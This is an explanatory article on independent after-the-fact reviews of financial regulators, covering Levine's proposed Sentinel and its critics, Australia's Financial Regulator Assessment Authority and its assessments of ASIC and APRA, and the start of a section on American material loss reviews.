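# Independent after-the-fact reviews of financial, safety and AI regulators

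## What it means to review a regulator, and why a separate reviewer was proposed

A regulator is a public body that makes an industry or profession follow rules, as a banking supervisor does with banks. In an ex post (after-the-fact) performance review, someone outside the regulator's line of command assesses how well it carried out its mandate, meaning the objectives and functions given to it by a law or government instruction. Such reviews exist in finance, health care, nuclear power and aviation, some on a fixed timetable and some after a disaster.

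Suppose a city's food inspectorate has a legal mandate to protect diners from food poisoning. In a year, its inspectors visit 4,000 kitchens and close 60 of them. Those visits and closures are outputs, the things the inspectorate itself does, and they are easy to count. The outcome is what changes in the world, in this case the number of people who fall ill after eating out. Suppose that number drops by a fifth, but the summer was cool and two large restaurant chains bought new refrigerators for reasons unrelated to the inspections. These may explain part of the drop, and working out how much of it the inspectorate caused is the problem of attribution. That requires estimating a counterfactual, the number of people who would have fallen ill had the inspectors acted differently, which nobody can observe.

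Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. No one has to be bribed. Restaurant inspectors, for example, spend their working days in kitchens, many are former cooks, and a few hope to end their careers as well-paid hygiene advisers to a restaurant chain. After some years, ordering a decent owner to close starts to feel cruel. Output figures may not reveal capture, since a captured inspectorate can still make 4,000 visits.

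A performance reviewer takes the rules more or less as they are and examines what the inspectorate did with them. Several other kinds of scrutiny look similar. When the owner of a closed restaurant appeals, a tribunal decides whether the inspectors were right about that kitchen, and it learns nothing about the kitchens they never entered. A financial auditor checks that the inspectorate spent its money lawfully and kept honest books, which even an ineffective inspectorate can do. An economist might ask whether the rule on how long cooked rice can stand is worth what it costs restaurants, but that is a judgement on the rule, and inspectors can enforce a bad rule well. The line between reviewing the inspectorate and reviewing the rules is hard to hold in practice, because a reviewer may discover, for example, that inspectors had no power to enter a kitchen at night, which is a fault in the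 law.

Performance reviews of regulators commonly take three forms. A standing reviewer, such as Australia's Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, is a permanent body that examines a regulator on a fixed cycle, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An event-triggered review follows a failure, loss or accident. Reviewers then have a concrete case to examine, but knowing the outcome exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. In a peer review, staff of other countries' regulators do the work, usually under an international body. *Transnational Peer Review for Regulating Financial Stability* (Svetiev, 2025) describes how efforts to strengthen financial supervision after the crises of the 2000s reinforced the practice. Peers know the job from experience, but they may be lenient because they know their own regulators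 will be reviewed too.

### What courts, legislatures, auditors and ministries leave out

Democracies already have institutions that watch their regulators, so anyone who wants a separate reviewer has to explain what those institutions miss. Michael Reddell (2014), then on the staff of New Zealand's central bank, went through that country's existing institutions in *Thoughts Prompted by "Guardians of Finance"*.

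Courts can review whether a regulator acted lawfully. But those who go to court are usually regulated firms, each case depends on its own details, and most firms treat suing their regulator as a last resort. Reddell argues more generally that regulated firms offer the public some protection against regulation that is too heavy but none against regulation that is too light. A bank's depositors would rarely know they had anything to complain about until the bank failed.

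Parliament has the most power over an agency because it can cut the agency's funding or abolish it. In New Zealand, around half of Parliament's 120 members belonged to the governing parties and often had little interest in asking hard questions, and its committees had few staff to scrutinise an agency full of specialists. Reddell contrasts this with the well-staffed committees of the US Congress. But those committees did not prevent the American failures that gave rise to the case for a separate reviewer.

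The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, does some of what a performance reviewer would do. According to a review by Eric Tymoigne, an economist at Lewis & Clark College, the book *Guardians of Finance* argues that the office is insufficient for finance because it covers a very wide range of subjects, has no independent budget and does not pay market salaries. Ministries have to keep working with the agencies they oversee. New Zealand's State Services Commission, for example, appraised the heads of government departments, but it needed good relations with those departments on many issues and tended not to examine the substance of their advice. New Zealand's finance minister could also commission a performance audit of the central bank, but Reddell notes that no minister had done so by 2014.

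Reddell's most telling example is the board of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which had the legal job of monitoring how the governor carried out the bank's functions but did little. It had no analysts of its own, its secretary was one of the bank's senior managers, and the governor sat on it. Its annual report for the year to June 2007 gave no hint that much tougher capital and liquidity requirements for banks might be worth considering. Within a few years the Reserve Bank had adopted such requirements, although in Reddell's view the underlying risks had not changed. He adds that even a well-equipped monitor would fail if it looked only at results, because they take too long to appear. If the goal were no more than one major bank failure in a century, nobody could tell in any given year whether policy was on course to meet it.

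### The Sentinel

Ross Levine, an economist then at Brown University, based his case for a separate reviewer on the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. He set out the argument in *The Governance of Financial Regulation* (Levine 2010) for the annual conference of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Barth, Caprio and Levine (2012) made the reviewer, which they call the Sentinel, the main proposal of their book *Guardians of Finance*.

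The Sentinel could demand any information it wanted from regulators and financial firms, but it would have no other power and could not change or reverse any rule. The law would have to say plainly that its right to information overrides an agency's wish for secrecy. Its one duty would be to assess financial regulation and report every year to the legislature and the executive. It would also publish the information it collected, perhaps after a delay. In Levine's American version, the president would appoint its senior members and the Senate would confirm them, for long, staggered terms so that no single administration could appoint them all. Those members could not take money from the financial industry, even after leaving. The staff would include lawyers, economists, former supervisors and people with senior experience in private finance, all on market salaries. Under the definitions above,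 the Sentinel is a standing reviewer with an unusually wide brief, because it would judge both the rules and the way regulators apply them, across every financial agency.

The argument for a separate reviewer begins with Levine's account of the financial crisis. He says American regulators repeatedly knew that their policies were making the financial system more fragile, had the power to change them, and chose not to. One of his main examples is how bank capital rules treated credit default swaps.

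A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners first. A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan or a security. The buyer pays a fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. In 1996 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and a supervisor of banks, allowed banks to hold less capital against assets on which they had bought this protection. The capital rules then treated the asset as carrying the risk of whoever sold the swap. The insurer AIG had the top credit rating, AAA, so a bundle of subprime mortgages covered by an AIG swap counted as AAA too. A bank with $10 billion of ordinary commercial loans could buy swaps on them, cut the capital behind them from about $800 million to under $200 million, and put the difference into riskier and more profitable assets. By 2007 the largest US commercial banks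 had bought $7.9 trillion of such protection.

This depended on the swaps' sellers being able to pay. In 2007 AIG had a notional exposure of about $500 billion to these and related contracts, on a capital base of about $100 billion that also had to support its traditional insurance business. According to Levine, who draws on journalists' accounts and internal Fed documents, the Fed saw the trouble coming. In 2004 Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, was worried about the lack of information on the swaps, and the FBI publicly warned of an epidemic of mortgage fraud. By 2006 the Fed was aware of AIG's growing fragility. Yet it had reaffirmed its capital policy in a formal letter in 2004, and it kept the policy in place as the warnings accumulated.

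In a 2012 interview with Deb Baum of Brown University, Levine distinguished what motivated the regulators from what allowed them to act as they did. He attributed the latter to a monopoly on information and expertise. Congress, the Treasury and the public could not easily find out what the Fed knew about its capital rules, and even if they had, they would have struggled to argue with the Fed about alternatives. At a seminar at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, he gave this monopoly more weight than capture. The swaps example supports him only in part, because outsiders had some of the information. The FBI's warning was public, and by his own account hedge funds had warned the Treasury as well as the Fed by 2007. But no outsider had both the right to see the Fed's files and the job of asking why the capital rule was still in place, as the Sentinel would have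 had.

He proposed a separate reviewer because regulators can be biased without being corrupt. Lobbyists shape legislation, and people move between the agencies and the banks, but he finds an explanation from sport more useful. In *Scorecasting*, the economist Tobias Moskowitz and the sports writer Jon Wertheim found that home teams win so often mainly because referees and umpires favour them. The officials do not cheat or believe they are biased, but they conform to the crowd around them, especially in the games that matter most. For a financial regulator, the home crowd is the financial industry. *The Guardians of Finance*, a set of slides by Barth, Caprio and Levine on their book, adds an Irish case. Patrick Honohan, the governor of Ireland's central bank, traced his country's banking crisis to an overly deferential regulatory approach and a reluctance to "rock the boat".

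Electronic monitoring of balls and strikes reduces the bias in baseball. An umpire who knows that a machine is checking him calls pitches more fairly, and Levine told Baum that the Sentinel would work the same way, correcting regulators' decisions before they made them. This claim is important for any after-the-fact review because it means that most of the benefit could come from the expectation of a report, and little from the report itself. So far, the claim rests on an analogy with baseball, where a machine settles within a second whether the ball crossed the plate and both teams accept the answer. It may take ten years to learn whether a capital rule was too loose, and experts may still disagree.

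Levine gives another reason to keep the reviewer separate from the regulator. Officials who have approved a practice find it awkward to oppose it later, because that amounts to admitting a mistake. Agencies also avoid criticising one another for fear of a turf war. The Sentinel, the proposed reviewer, would have no past approvals to defend and no territory to protect.

### The objections

Howard Davies, who had chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority until 2003, was a discussant at the 2010 conference. His *Comments on Ross Levine's paper* accepts much of the history, including the account of the swaps market, but disagrees about the cause. Davies puts less weight on capture and more on groupthink, a belief shared by regulators, central bankers and politicians that markets correct themselves and that a firm's managers know best what it can bear. He adds that banks in Britain didn't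 need to lobby much because politicians argued their case unprompted. Every time he appeared before Parliament as chairman, he says, members attacked him for regulating too intrusively.

If Davies is right, the Sentinel has a problem, because it would recruit from the same professions as the regulators, and its economists would have learned the same theories. But Levine quotes a study of internal Fed documents that concluded that, whatever the top officials thought, their subordinates understood how serious the problem was. The consensus was therefore weaker below the top, and a reviewer with a right to see the files could have found and quoted the dissenters.

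Reddell thinks nobody would have listened to a Sentinel. Regulators who pushed for much stricter policies during the boom would most likely have lost their influence or their jobs, and he sees no reason why a Sentinel would have done better. In his view, either Congress would have disbanded it, because it would have had few natural defenders, or it would have published good research that had no effect until after the crash, when everyone would have conceded that the research had merit.

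In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US regulator then led by Brooksley Born, issued a discussion document that called for more disclosure, better record-keeping and controls on fraud in the market for privately traded derivatives, which included credit default swaps. The Fed, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission obtained a six-month moratorium on her plans, and in 2000 Congress exempted the market from government oversight altogether. Levine tells the story to show how hard senior officials worked to keep the market opaque. It also shows that a public body asking for transparency could be overruled even when it was itself a regulator.

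Levine has not answered Reddell directly, but the 2010 paper anticipates the point. He expects that policymakers and the public would find the Sentinel difficult to ignore because of its standing, expertise and access to information. Regulators could still rebut its findings and persuade politicians to reject its advice, but they would have to argue in the open. The Born affair counts against this prediction, although Born's commission was a rival regulator with its own powers, and a body without any might have provoked less resistance. New Zealand's experience, as Reddell describes it, is mixed. The country has a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, whose main power is to require information, who had a staff of 16 in 2014, and who reviews policy in a field with similarly long lags. Its Monetary and Economic Council, which commented on economic policy in the 1960s and 1970s but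 had no power, no longer exists.

The Sentinel is supposed to say how far regulation serves the public interest. Perhaps the most fundamental objection, according to Davies, is that this relies on a "heroic assumption" that a group of well-meaning experts could determine what the public interest is. Before the crisis, many people believed that subprime lending served it very well, since it let poor families buy homes. Such judgements are partly political, and more information does not settle them. I think this objection weakens the case for the Sentinel's wide brief more than the case for performance review. A reviewer who asks whether a regulator met its statutory objectives can use the legislature's standard, at least where the statute is specific. Often it is not, and Reddell complains that statutory goals, where they exist at all, are rather vague.

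Davies also doubts that politicians would pay for a public body with minimal accountability to them and salaries outside the normal limits. Others worry about where the chain of supervision ends. *The Regulatory Path to Full Employment*, an opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group, asks who will regulate the people who regulate the regulators. A 2011 post on the economics site Econlib welcomed the Sentinel and argued for independent auditors for other agencies too, starting with homeland security. A reader similarly objected in a comment, asking what would keep the auditors independent if politicians controlled their budget. Gill Marcus (2010), in her *Comments* as governor of South Africa's central bank, found the analysis of American failures compelling but did not think it showed a need for further layers of regulation.

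Levine responds to the charge that the world has enough regulatory bodies by arguing that no existing one has the independence, standing and information to challenge the major agencies. He grants that the Sentinel could make mistakes or be corrupted, like anything else. As safeguards, he offers staggered terms, a ban on industry money and the lack of any power worth capturing except the power to publish. Reddell reports that the proposal would fund the Sentinel through a prior claim on seignorage, the profit that a state makes from issuing money. This would partly answer the Econlib reader but strengthen Davies's complaint about accountability, and there seems to be no way to satisfy both.

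Internal audit and a privately funded reviewer would both be cheaper options. Levine dismisses internal audit because it checks whether an agency followed particular rules, when the question is how regulation as a whole affects the economy. Davies considers that an American view. His old agency twice published internal audit reports that embarrassed it, on the insurer Equitable Life and on the bank Northern Rock, and both led to changes in regulatory practice. But both reports came after the firm was in trouble, so they are poor evidence that internal auditors would speak up during a boom. Davies also suggests that a charitable foundation could pay for a private Sentinel, modeled on the "shadow" committees of economists who monitor central banks' interest-rate decisions. Such a body would be independent of politicians, but it would presumably have no legal right to see regulators' information,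 which was the one power Levine thought essential.

Despite his doubts, Reddell proposed a similar body for New Zealand, a Macroeconomic Council of perhaps 15 staff with the right to obtain information from the Treasury, the central bank and the financial regulators. He expected it to bring small improvements in policy, more disciplined decisions and better grounds for the public to trust unelected officials, but he did not expect it to prevent a crisis. He thought it would be hard to staff, because in a small country the few people who could do the work are mostly insiders already or hope to be. He suggested looking for candidates who would regard it as their last big job.

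## Australia's permanent reviewer of its financial regulators

Australia has had a standing reviewer of its financial regulators since 2021, with a much narrower job than Levine's Sentinel. It grew out of a Royal Commission (a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence) into misconduct by banks, financial advisers and superannuation funds, which hold Australians' retirement savings. The retired judge Kenneth Hayne, who led the inquiry between 2017 and 2019, harshly criticised the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which he thought was failing to hold firms to account when they broke the law. He recommended that an independent authority keep watch on ASIC and the other main financial regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA).

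The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation funds, so that they can pay what they owe. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates conduct in areas including companies, markets, financial advice and consumer credit. A June 2021 law set up the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) to report on the "effectiveness and capability" of both. According to *About FRAA*, the FRAA's reports should complement the scrutiny that the two regulators already receive.

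The FRAA has three part-time members, whom the minister appoints for five-year terms. Treasury staff act as their secretariat. Under the 2021 law, the members had to give the minister a report on each regulator every two years, which then went to Parliament, and the minister could ask for extra reports at any time. They cannot order the regulators to do anything. Kavanagh reported in *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed* that the law also stops them from commenting on specific enforcement actions or decisions, to protect the regulators' independence.

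That bar has an obvious rationale, since a firm fighting ASIC in court could otherwise cite a critical report against it. But it also prevents the FRAA from tracing a single failure through the files to see who knew what, and when.

The FRAA's secretariat is also a weak point. Hayne wanted an independent authority, but the FRAA's staff belong to the Treasury, whose minister issues a formal statement of what the government expects of ASIC. They may find it awkward to conclude that ASIC performed badly because of its instructions or its budget.

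### The 2022 review of ASIC

ASIC does too much to examine all at once, so the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority divided its work into modules and planned to cover them over successive reviews. The first, *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022), examined how ASIC sets priorities and makes decisions, how it monitors firms and markets (surveillance), and how it grants licences. It left out enforcement, meaning the investigations and court cases that follow when ASIC suspects a breach, and how ASIC sorts reports of misconduct from the public and industry. The surveillance and licensing teams accounted for 22% of ASIC's budget.

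ASIC gave the FRAA a self-assessment, which the FRAA compared with other people's views. The FRAA hired Boston Consulting Group to run two surveys. The first received replies from 806 ASIC employees, a 41% response rate. The second received 82 replies from outside ASIC, mostly through industry associations that forwarded the questions to their members. The FRAA also received 21 written submissions, held focus groups with ASIC's senior staff, and consulted consumer groups, former ASIC leaders and ten foreign regulators.

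ASIC's staff rated the agency much more highly than the outsiders did. Of the staff, 76% said their team had the right skills, while 13% of the outsiders thought ASIC's people had the right skills to make regulatory decisions. Between 60% and 65% of surveillance staff thought the various kinds of surveillance achieved their purpose. Only 22% of the outsiders agreed that ASIC watched the right mix of firms and activities, and only 4% agreed that it tried to keep down the burden on those it watched.

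Neither group's opinions are very reliable evidence. Staff have reasons to think well of their own work. The outsiders came largely from the firms that ASIC regulates, and a firm that finds ASIC's demands for documents excessive may be one that ASIC should be examining. The FRAA made some allowance for this, but noted that some of ASIC's own surveillance staff shared the worry about skills, including one who wrote that surveillance tended to catch the obvious problems and miss the technical ones.

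The survey could hardly capture the experience of people who had lost money because ASIC did too little. Consumer groups spoke for these people and were fairly positive about ASIC's recent work, such as its reviews of mortgage brokers and of "buy now, pay later" lending.

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority found no evidence that ASIC's surveillance activities failed to achieve the desired outcomes, which is much weaker than evidence that they succeeded. ASIC chose the report's concrete examples of success, which came from its self-assessment. In one, ASIC reviewed the registrations of auditors of self-managed retirement funds, after which more than 500 auditors took steps to meet their obligations and 75 lost their registration.

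The FRAA came closest to testing an outcome in its chapter on licensing. Licensing is supposed to keep dishonest and incompetent firms out of the market, so one test of it is what happens after firms are licensed. ASIC did not track this, but at the FRAA's request it produced a snapshot of the 939 financial services licences it had granted between July 2019 and April 2022. Someone had reported misconduct by 71 of the licensees (7.6%), and ASIC had opened enforcement investigations into three.

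The FRAA explained why this percentage is weak evidence that ASIC licenses the right firms. ASIC assesses a firm at one moment, and the firm may start to misbehave later in ways that no assessor could foresee. Many reports of misconduct turn out to be unfounded, and nobody knows what percentage would count as good. The FRAA also found that firms had taken four refusals to the appeals tribunal in three years and lost every time, which suggests that ASIC was not turning away suitable applicants. But appeals don't reveal licences that ASIC should have refused, because no one appeals against those.

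The FRAA's overall verdict was that ASIC was "generally effective and capable in the areas reviewed", with important opportunities to do better. It made four recommendations:

- ASIC needed a substantial improvement in its data and technology, along with a change of culture to make use of it.
- It should improve the quality of its dealings with firms, consumer groups and others.
- It should get better at measuring its own effectiveness, and publish the results.
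- It should broaden the mix of skills among its staff.

Spending figures supported the first. ASIC spent about 10% of its budget on technology, compared with 17% at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 21% at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, although the agencies account for such spending differently. The FRAA partly blamed the government, which sets ASIC's capital budget, so having Treasury staff did not prevent it from criticising the government in this case.

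The third recommendation fits poorly with the verdict. ASIC had no established measures of what its planning or licensing achieved, and had only begun to develop them for surveillance. If ASIC could not tell whether its work was producing results, it is hard to see how the FRAA could, and the FRAA admitted that there were no settled metrics for its assessment. "Effective" in this report therefore mainly means that ASIC's processes looked sensible and no one had produced strong evidence against them.

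The FRAA's second report, on APRA, followed in 2023. It covered superannuation but not banking or insurance, as the Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA), an industry body, noted in a letter to the FRAA titled *Draft Financial System and Regulator Metrics Framework* (2023). AFMA still called the two reports an excellent basis for reform. It said that together they had raised concerns about regulators' priorities, staffing and technology, and about the lack of attention to unlisted assets, which do not trade on an exchange and so have no ready market price.

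### A Senate committee reaches a very different verdict

In October 2022, three months after the FRAA delivered its report on ASIC, the Senate's economics committee began an inquiry into how ASIC investigates misconduct and enforces the law. The inquiry took 20 months, with 197 submissions and five public hearings, according to Money Management's *What does Bragg’s final ASIC inquiry report recommend?*. The committee published its conclusions in July 2024. Its first two recommendations, in the Parliament of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission investigation and enforcement* (2024), are that the government recognise that ASIC "has comprehensively failed to fulfil its regulatory remit" and that the government strongly consider splitting ASIC in two.

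In the report's *Executive summary*, the Australian parliamentary committee complained that ASIC does not pursue most allegations. In 2021–22 ASIC took no further action on 66% of the reports of misconduct it received from the public. The committee heard evidence that ASIC investigates around one in a hundred reports. When insolvency practitioners, who wind up failed companies, file the legally required reports on those companies, ASIC generally replies within 40 seconds with an automated email saying it will do nothing more. Its referrals to the federal prosecution service fell from 86 in 2018–19 to 41 in 2022–23. Meanwhile, its resources grew from A$607 million in 2016–17 to A$861 million in 2021–22.

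The committee also examined individual cases, which the FRAA may not do. One involved Dixon Advisory, a financial advice firm that ASIC took to court in 2020 for failing to act in its clients' best interests. After two years the firm agreed to a penalty of A$7.2 million, which ASIC says the firm will probably never pay. Claims in the case exceed A$386 million, and no one has faced criminal charges.

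These findings are serious, but some are worded more strongly than the evidence supports. The proportion of reports that ASIC investigates is a measure of output and does not show how many of the other reports deserved investigation. ASIC called the focus on this figure "oversimplified and superficial" and added that it is not a complaint-handling body. The committee also called a four-year ban on a director involved in the failure of eight companies manifestly inadequate, although ASIC can impose a ban of at most five years.

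Andrew Bragg, the opposition senator who chaired the committee, wrote in *ASIC Inquiry Reports* (Bragg 2024) that he and his colleagues had set up the inquiry because "it was clear ASIC was failing". The FRAA could fairly be accused of going easy on ASIC, but its members had not announced their conclusion before reviewing it.

Much of the sharp disagreement between the two public bodies, which examined ASIC two years apart, comes from the scope of their reviews. The committee's worst findings concern what ASIC does after someone reports misconduct, and the FRAA had excluded both the sorting of those reports and enforcement from its review. The FRAA's verdict that ASIC was "generally effective and capable" applied only "in the areas reviewed", so it does not contradict the figure of 66%.

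The review's limited scope does not fully explain its findings, because the work it left out affects the work it covered. ASIC chooses which firms to put under surveillance partly from reports of misconduct, so if it handles those reports badly, it will also tend to watch the wrong firms. The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority found no strong evidence that ASIC targeted its surveillance badly, but it did not examine how ASIC handles the reports, even though it had acknowledged that licensing, surveillance and enforcement are interrelated.

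The FRAA and the committee agreed on some points. ASIC staff told the FRAA that teams worked in isolation and rarely shared information well, and the committee heard of investigations in which ASIC had no means of passing information between teams or seemed to have lost the information. Both thought ASIC should publish more about its results.

The FRAA and the committee disagree mainly about how a good regulator should work. The FRAA wanted ASIC to be more open and collaborative with the people it deals with, and argued that this need not compromise its independence. The committee wanted ASIC to take all serious suspected breaches to court, and criticised a "lighter" approach it had adopted during the pandemic, which relied on early contact with firms and on their cooperation. More evidence about ASIC would not fully settle the disagreement, because the two sides would interpret it differently.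 For example, a drop in court cases could mean that cooperation is working or that ASIC has become too lenient.

The FRAA and the committee also differ on ASIC's remit. The FRAA noted that the remit was among the broadest held by comparable regulators and assessed ASIC within it, whereas the committee thought the remit itself was the problem. That conclusion went well beyond the committee's task, since "comprehensively failed" covers licensing and surveillance as well as investigation and enforcement.

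The committee's three Labor senators, whose party was in government, did not accept the first two recommendations. They explained why in the Parliament of Australia's *Government Senators' additional comments*, which they said they wrote instead of a dissenting report because they agreed that ASIC could improve. They had 24 hours to study the chair's draft, which in their view reduced almost two years of evidence to "little more than a headline" and gave no detail on how a split would work. They supported more open reporting on what happens to allegations of misconduct, but without a new law.

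The Labor senators mentioned the FRAA's review only as one of several that had discussed ASIC's wide remit. They did not quote its favourable verdict, even though it was only two years old and they were disputing the claim that ASIC had comprehensively failed. The committee thought well enough of the FRAA to suggest that it oversee ASIC's enforcement results in future.

### The attempt to measure a regulator

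The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) knew that opinions and self-assessments were a weak basis for judging regulators, so in June 2023 it published a plan to add quantitative metrics, the *Draft Financial System and Regulator Metrics Framework* (2023). Hayne had proposed something similar, a comprehensive list of items on which to judge each agency. The FRAA believed that no independent authority anywhere was using quantitative metrics to assess a regulator's effectiveness.

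The framework starts by defining a good financial system as efficient, resilient and fair. The FRAA broke these qualities into eight outcomes and assigned metrics to each. There are 58 metrics in all, some of them still under development. The table gives one metric for each outcome.

| Quality | Outcome | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Markets are competitive | Share of the market held by the four largest banks |
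| Efficiency | New firms can enter if they meet the requirements | Average time ASIC takes to decide on a licence |
| Efficiency | Finance is available | Annual growth in credit |
| Resilience | The system is stable | Share of the money owed to customers of APRA-regulated firms that is not lost through failures |
| Resilience | People have confidence in the system | Public trust in financial services, from a survey |
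| Fairness | Firms and traders behave with integrity | "Market cleanliness", explained below |
| Fairness | Regulators act against misconduct | Average time ASIC takes to complete an investigation |
| Fairness | Consumers who suffer loss get redress | Compensation awarded through the financial complaints body |

Market cleanliness is a way of estimating insider trading. Analysts take company announcements that moved the share price and count how many came after an abnormal price movement in the same direction. If this happens often, some traders may have known the news early.

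Two of the metrics followed from the licensing chapter of the 2022 review, in which the FRAA suggested that ASIC monitor reports of misconduct by new licensees and use them alongside appeal results. By June 2023, ASIC was piloting both measures. This small change is one of the few at ASIC that can be matched to a specific suggestion from the FRAA.

The FRAA acknowledged that many of the metrics can be read in two ways. More compensation may mean more misconduct, or it may mean that the complaints system is working. A bank with capital well above the minimum is safer, but it may be using its money inefficiently. For such reasons the FRAA set no targets and planned to keep relying mainly on its existing criteria, which include efficiency, fairness and accountability, with the metrics as an extra source.

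The FRAA also acknowledged that the strength of the financial system is not a reliable measure of how good its regulators are, because they don't control everything that affects it. The central bank sets interest rates, courts decide cases, the tax office and the competition authority make their own decisions, and global economic conditions change. Results may also take many years to show, so a healthy system today may reflect the work of regulators who have since retired. Some large risks become visible only once the damage has begun. The FRAA said it would assess causation carefully when it used the metrics, but it did not say how.

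The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA) declined to contribute while the FRAA was drafting its list of metrics, but objected strongly once the list was public. By AFMA's count, 29 of 43 metrics measured the financial system rather than the regulators. That total doesn't match the 58 metrics in the published list, and AFMA also left counts of ASIC's surveillance and court cases off its list of regulator metrics, which seems odd. But a recount supports its complaint, since around two-thirds of the full list concerns the wider system. The FRAA intended some of these metrics only as background, but it had not marked which ones, and it asked in its consultation whether it should.

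AFMA also invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. It argued that if the FRAA judged ASIC by convictions and fines, ASIC would have a reason to inflate minor matters and press for the largest penalties. Unclear laws can also lead to more court cases, so a rise in cases might not reflect better enforcement.

Its argument about market cleanliness is quite persuasive. Suppose two mining companies would obviously be worth more together, and commodity prices make a merger more sensible every week. Traders who work this out will buy shares in the likely target, and its price will rise before the announcement even though nobody has leaked anything. The metric would count these trades as suspicious, although they were based on good analysis.

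The association's most damaging point may be that few of the main issues raised in the FRAA's first two reports would have shown up in these metrics. Metrics cannot easily show that a regulator is working on the wrong things, though people who deal with the regulator might notice.

AFMA's proposed replacement would also be biased. AFMA wanted metrics on regulatory burden and regulators' efficiency, and more surveys of regulated firms. A reviewer using these would quickly hear about a regulator that asks for too many documents but much less about one that asks for too few, which was closer to Hayne's complaint.

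AFMA asked the FRAA to put the project on hold until it had members again. By July 2023, two years after the FRAA was created, it had no panel to decide what to do with the metrics. The FRAA had planned to keep refining them until its next review of ASIC, which the government had by then decided to postpone.

### From every two years to every five

The 2022 report said the FRAA would review ASIC again in 2023–24, examining different functions and checking progress on the recommendations. Instead, before the FRAA had reviewed either regulator twice, the government announced in its 2023–24 budget that the FRAA would report every five years.

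The change took a while to get through Parliament. In March 2024 the Governance Institute, a professional body, responded to an earlier bill by urging senators to keep the two-year cycle (Ford, 2024). That July the Senate committee recommended that the government reverse its decision. In October 2025 the change came before the Senate in a new bill, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Financial Systems and Other Measures) Bill 2025*. The public had one week to make submissions (Parliament of Australia, 2025), and the committee reported less than two weeks after that.

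The government argued that reviews would become less frequent but more thorough. Labor and Green senators on the committee accepted this, according to Financial Newswire's *Govt, Green Senators back less oversight of ASIC, APRA*. They also argued that ASIC and APRA needed time to carry out the recommendations and that the effects needed time to reach the industries they regulate.

This argument has some merit, because rebuilding an agency's technology takes years, and a reviewer who returns after two may find little except plans. But the argument depends on the reviews becoming much broader. The FRAA covered three areas of ASIC in its first review. If it covered that few every five years, some of ASIC's functions would go unreviewed for a very long time.

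AFMA had made a similar calculation about APRA in its 2023 letter, warning that a review of APRA's work on banks and insurers might not be completed until 2033, about 12 years after the FRAA was created. It also said that data from the first years of a five-year period would be out of date by the time the FRAA used them, and that the FRAA would in effect be inactive for three years in every five. AFMA suggested a three-year cycle, with the FRAA also reviewing the competition regulator and the anti-money-laundering agency so that it would always have work to do. In its submission on the 2025 bill, AFMA argued that a five-year cycle was too slow for the pace of change in finance.

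The complaint came from an association of financial firms, which wanted more frequent reviews of the agencies that police its members. Firms may simply value a place to air their grievances about regulators, and the 2022 review had given them one.

The opposition senators on the 2025 committee objected for another reason. The Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* noted that Hayne had specifically asked for a report on each regulator every two years. The senators feared that a regulator could underperform for five years before Parliament heard about it. The government thought a longer gap between reviews would allow time to carry out recommendations, but the senators thought it would remove the pressure to do so.

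Their main example was the collapse of Shield and First Guardian, two investment schemes that had taken in retirement savings. By the senators' figures, more than 12,000 people had lost over A$1 billion. APRA's role was indirect. In its *Opening Statement to Senate Economics Legislation Committee* (2026), APRA acknowledged the "devastating financial impact" on thousands of people. It described its job as making sure that the trustees who run superannuation funds follow the rules on choosing and monitoring investments.

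The collapses show what is at stake when regulators are slow, but they are weaker evidence about the review cycle. The FRAA had already examined APRA's superannuation work in 2023, and it could not have reported on either scheme as a single case. A general review of how APRA and ASIC handle risky investment options might have helped, but the minister could have requested one at any point in the cycle.

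Parliament passed the bill, and the five-year cycle was already law when the government tabled its formal response to the 2024 inquiry on 27 August 2026 (Australian Government, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission report*, 2026).

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (FRAA) must now report on both regulators by 30 June 2028 and once every five financial years after that. The amended law no longer requires it to have members at any particular time, so it can lawfully consist of only a secretariat. In August 2026 the FRAA said a new panel would be appointed before the next assessments began, but gave no names or date. It has not yet reviewed ASIC's enforcement, which Hayne criticised most sharply.

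## The American review that follows a costly bank failure: Silicon Valley Bank

Australia's reviewer works to a timetable and is not allowed to comment on single cases, whereas American law requires a review of bank supervision only after a bank has failed at great cost. The reviewer must then examine in detail how that bank was supervised.

When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays at least the first $250,000 of each depositor's money from an insurance fund. If the failure is likely to cost the fund more than $50 million, section 38(k) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires a material loss review by the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank. The inspector general has six months to work out why the bank's problems led to such a large loss, review the agency's supervision, and recommend changes where appropriate. If the loss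 is smaller, the inspector general only has to report why the authorities closed the bank and whether anything unusual about the case justifies an in-depth review.

An inspector general runs an office within a federal agency that audits and investigates that agency. The office has a legal right to see the agency's records and a duty to report to Congress. It is outside the supervisors' line of command, so it is more independent than an ordinary internal audit team, but it is still much closer to the agency than Levine's Sentinel would be. The President appoints the inspectors general of the large federal departments and the Senate confirms them, but the Federal Reserve's leaders choose the Fed's inspector general.

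### How the bank failed

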